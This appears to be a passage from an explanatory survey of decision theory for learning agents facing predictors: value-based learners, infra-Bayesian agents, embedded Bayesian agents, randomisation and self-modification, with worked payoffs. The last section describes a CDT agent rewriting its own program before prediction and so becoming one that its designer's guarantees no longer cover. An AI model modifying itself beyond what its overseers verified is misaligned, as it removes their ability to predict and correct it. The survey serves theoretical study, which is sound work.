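Eisenstat's theorem assumes feedback about actions the agent didn't take, which an agent can't get on its own. Demski suggests in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that a human supervisor could supply some of it. The supervisor could point out estimates that look badly wrong, such as a belief that tails would have beaten an opponent that sees every coin. But the supervisor couldn't check every option in every decision, and Demski reports that people are not good at giving feedback as numerical rewards.

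### What value-based learners settle on

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms are value-based. They estimate the payoff from each action, update that estimate after each result, and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how such learners behave when payoffs depend on the learner's policy as well as its action.

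The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose an experiment has the car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers don't know which. The experiment may show that careful driving is better, because it prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys. But once everyone knows that these cars always drive carefully, people may cut in front of them, making journeys much longer than the experiment suggested.

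Their main theorem assumes that the learner comes to choose only actions with the highest estimated value and that, if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, the learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one under which no action is better than those the policy takes. If another action were better, its estimated value would eventually be higher, and the learner would change its policy.

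In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. One box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise 0. Both boxes pay 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. Then:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 5 + 10p

Average payoff of the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But taking both is better by 5 at every value of p, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5. A learner that keeps exploring can't converge to any other policy. One that stops exploring might continue taking one box, because it no longer finds out that taking both would earn more.

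When payoffs change smoothly with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An "epsilon-greedy" learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but explores with a small probability, so its policy never mixes evenly and cannot converge. If survival is worth 10 and the learner goes to one city with probability 0.99, its average payoff is 20 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.2, compared with 5 for choosing each city half the time.

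An opponent that foresees the agent's actual move doesn't create this difficulty. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor has a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The same is true of matching pennies. The learner gets 0 for showing heads or tails and 1/4 for declining, so its estimates approach those figures and it learns to decline.

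Suppose the opponent foresees only the policy, and shows either side of its coin with equal probability when it expects the agent to decline. Consider an epsilon-greedy learner that has an opt-out and estimates payoffs with running averages. While it is mostly declining, its occasional experiments with heads win half the time, so its estimate for heads rises above 1/4. It then starts showing heads deliberately, the opponent matches it, and it loses until the estimate falls again. About one deliberate loss cancels each experiment, so as experiments become rarer, the learner declines in nearly every round and averages close to 1/4. This is better than always playing, which earns 0, although mixing evenly would have earned 1/2.

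"Softmax" learners can mix, because they give each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. They start by choosing almost at random and gradually favour the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. If x is the probability of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5x and Damascus is worth 10x. The two are equal at x = 2/3. This is also the best policy, and it earns about 6.7. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the learner reliably reached this mixture if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

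Slow adjustment isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but a softmax learner near that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that the learner almost surely never converges.

They suspect that something similar happens in rock-paper-scissors when a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses with the same probabilities as the learner. A learner that always played rock would draw every round. But when it tries paper, it wins against rock, so it moves to paper and then to scissors. In their simulations the learners kept cycling, and epsilon-greedy ones took longer over each cycle, but they have no proof that the cycling continues forever.

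Bell and colleagues suggest extending value-based methods to detect and correct these failures, or estimating the payoff of a whole policy instead of each action. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) extends earlier work, which considered only exact copies of the agent, to environments in which several parts, possibly other agents, follow policies that depend on the agent's own.

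*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that simulate the agent to decide its reward. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it would have acted the same way had all its past rewards been 0, and -1 otherwise. A designer could use such environments to test how an agent performs when its actions are predicted.

### Choosing for the worst case

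Infra-Bayesian agents handle policy-dependent payoffs by being pessimistic. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them, but an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and judge each policy by how it does under the worst of them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind for simple problems in which the state doesn't change.

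The agent stores its beliefs as a set of evaluators. Each consists of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a fixed amount b. If f gives the payoff of each possible history, then:

Value under one evaluator = λ × (average of f under μ) + b

Value of a policy = lowest value under any evaluator in the set

The agent calculates this value for each policy on a list, which can include mixed strategies. It then selects the best policy and draws an action from it. After an observation, an ordinary Bayesian agent discards the possibilities it has ruled out. The infra-Bayesian agent adds their value to b. This is meant to keep its later preferences consistent with its earlier ones.

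Aryal and colleagues tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which takes one box with probability p. If the predictor's accuracy is α, it fills the opaque box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's expected payoff is therefore:

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Raising p, the probability of taking one box, from 0 to 1 changes the agent's expected payoff by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. With a 90% accurate predictor, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. Its choices don't show that it can learn to take one box, because the designers had already given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

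The paper also claims optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus and in the version with unequal cities, but gives no figures. These are the closest tests to matching pennies against a predictor. Unlike in Demski's game, the predictor knows only the agent's policy, so randomizing works, and the agent can't opt out. An infra-Bayesian agent should still handle the opt-out if it follows its own rule. If it considers it possible that the opponent foresees every move, its worst-case payoff is 0 however it plays, so it opts out and takes the 1/4.

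Pessimism reduces an agent's reward when the environment is harmless. In another experiment, one of two options gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better option sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The experimenters compared the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent that always took the option with the highest expected reward. The table gives each agent's median regret relative to the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in.

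| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's initial probability of a risky world | Bayesian agent's regret | Infra-Bayesian agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the large loss that a mistaken prior causes, but its regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's when nearly all worlds are safe. A designer therefore has to decide which dangers the agent should consider possible, which amounts to choosing a class of environments. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent works only with small sets of hypotheses, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

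### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that an agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. In most theories of reinforcement learning, the agent forms beliefs about an environment outside itself. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" instead form beliefs about whole universes that include the agent, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations.

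This leads to evidential reasoning because the agent's beliefs about itself and about others are linked. Two AI systems may behave alike because they run on the same underlying model, or because they separately found the same solution. An agent that knows this will treat its choice as evidence about the other's. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent whose initial beliefs favour simple universes will always expect some connection between its policy and its environment, since a universe with similar agents takes less information to describe.

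Such an agent would opt out of matching pennies, as other EDT agents do, if its model of the universe includes a predictor that matches its moves. The paper's introduction presents theorems about idealised agents and doesn't mention a test on such a game.

Those theorems require the agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, which contains the agent and others that predict it. Meulemans and colleagues give a mathematical construction that satisfies this requirement, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. In such cases the agents' play converges to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as it can given its beliefs, including those about how its choices relate to the others' choices.

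A designer who wants evidential reasoning in an agent that acts more than once also has to decide what counts as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found two natural versions of EDT for such agents, but only one of CDT. The first version of EDT treats only the next action as evidence, while the second also includes all the actions the agent plans to take later. Suppose an opponent pays a bonus today to agents that it expects to decline tomorrow. Only an agent using the second version would count its plan to decline tomorrow as evidence that it will get today's bonus.

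In both versions, the agent's model must give every action a positive probability, even if the agent's real policy is fixed. Everitt and colleagues accept that this makes the model slightly wrong about the agent. Otherwise, the agent can't evaluate some of its options, as in the 5-and-10 problem.

### Learning to use hidden randomness

If an opponent can foresee what an agent's program will do, but not how a separate coin will land, the designer can give the agent the coin, but the agent must also have a reason to use it. The man in Dicing with Death saw no benefit in tossing a coin because he already thought he had an even chance of surviving in either city. An agent that learns what each mixed strategy actually earns doesn't have this problem.

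Suppose the agent can choose a probability of showing heads, and that the opponent puts down whichever side that probability favours. The agent records the average payoff from each choice:

| Agent's choice | Opponent foresees the probability but not the toss | Opponent foresees the toss too |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Heads with probability 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Heads with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
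| Decline | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent learns to toss a fair coin against the first opponent and to decline against the second, without needing to be told which one it faces.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent will earn at least μ a round in the long run if one option's payoffs average μ and are random as far as the agent can tell. The result covers tossing a fair coin in matching pennies, which pays 1/2 on average. It also covers deterministic sequences that the agent can't predict, such as distant digits of π, provided the payoffs themselves remain unpredictable. A more powerful opponent could calculate the digits and match them, and the option would then pay 0.

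Demski sketches a similar argument for an agent that uses a logical inductor. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that perfectly predicts its decision but can't predict an extra source of randomness. Each of the agent's options is a mixture, such as "half rock and half paper" or "a third of each". If the opponent does its best in every round, the agent only has to learn that "a third of each" gets the best results.

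The opponent might instead lose on purpose for a while, so that the agent learns to trust a bad option. Demski's answer uses one of the traders whose bets set a logical inductor's probabilities, a trader that bets no option will beat equal mixing in the long run. If the trader loses money, the opponent has been letting the agent win. If it makes money, the agent comes to accept its forecast and mixes equally. Either way, the agent should eventually do at least as well as equal mixing. Demski offers this as a possible proof without working out the details.

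Putting mixtures on the agent's list of options also makes the list longer. With three moves and probabilities in steps of one tenth, there are 66 mixtures. An agent that chooses one mixture in each of ten situations has 66^10 policies, too many to try them all. It would need opponents that respond similarly to similar policies, as in Nguyen-Tang and Arora's last case.

Randomness can't help if the opponent can detect and punish it, as when the seller empties both boxes because she sees a buyer toss a coin. It also doesn't solve Newcomb's problem, where the best policy is to take one box every time.

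### Changing the agent before anyone predicts it

A CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor can improve its prospects by rewriting itself first. Suppose an opponent will read the agent's program tonight and then play 100 rounds of matching pennies against it, and the agent can decline any round and receive 1/4 instead. The agent can foresee that its present program will keep playing and win nothing. If it switches to a program that always declines before the opponent reads it, it will earn 25. The change causes the gain, so CDT recommends making it at any cost below 25. In Newcomb's problem, becoming an agent that takes one box is worth $999,000 if the predictor is perfect and hasn't yet made its prediction.

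Demski says that a permissive counterfactual-based agent, which may treat the predictor's box as fixed, should certainly modify itself if it might face a problem like Newcomb's. He also thinks that any proof that such an agent learns well would probably have to assume that it never meets these problems. This restricts the guarantee to a class of problems, as the environment view does. Outside that class, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that the designer's proof doesn't cover.

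Self-modification works only if it happens early enough, because a CDT agent that rewrites itself too late can make the same error as it does in deciding to play. If the opponent has already read the program and put down 100 coins, the agent treats all the coins as fixed. With even odds on each coin, it expects to win 50 with a new program that always shows heads and only 25 with one that always declines, so it prefers the program that plays. If the opponent foresaw this change as well, all 100 coins show heads and the agent wins nothing.

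Many real predictions may come too early for the agent to influence. For example, an opponent could base its forecast on records of an older version of the program. A designer can avoid some of this trouble by choosing the better policy before releasing the agent, instead of relying on the agent to replace its decision rule in time.

Demski suspects that his restrictive alternative, in which counterfactual expectations come to match conditional ones, would give an agent much less reason to rewrite itself when it faces Newcomb's problem, though as of 2021 he had not proved this. Such an agent would still want to change itself before a counterfactual mugging, so the designer would also have to make it follow the policy it would have chosen before the coin toss.
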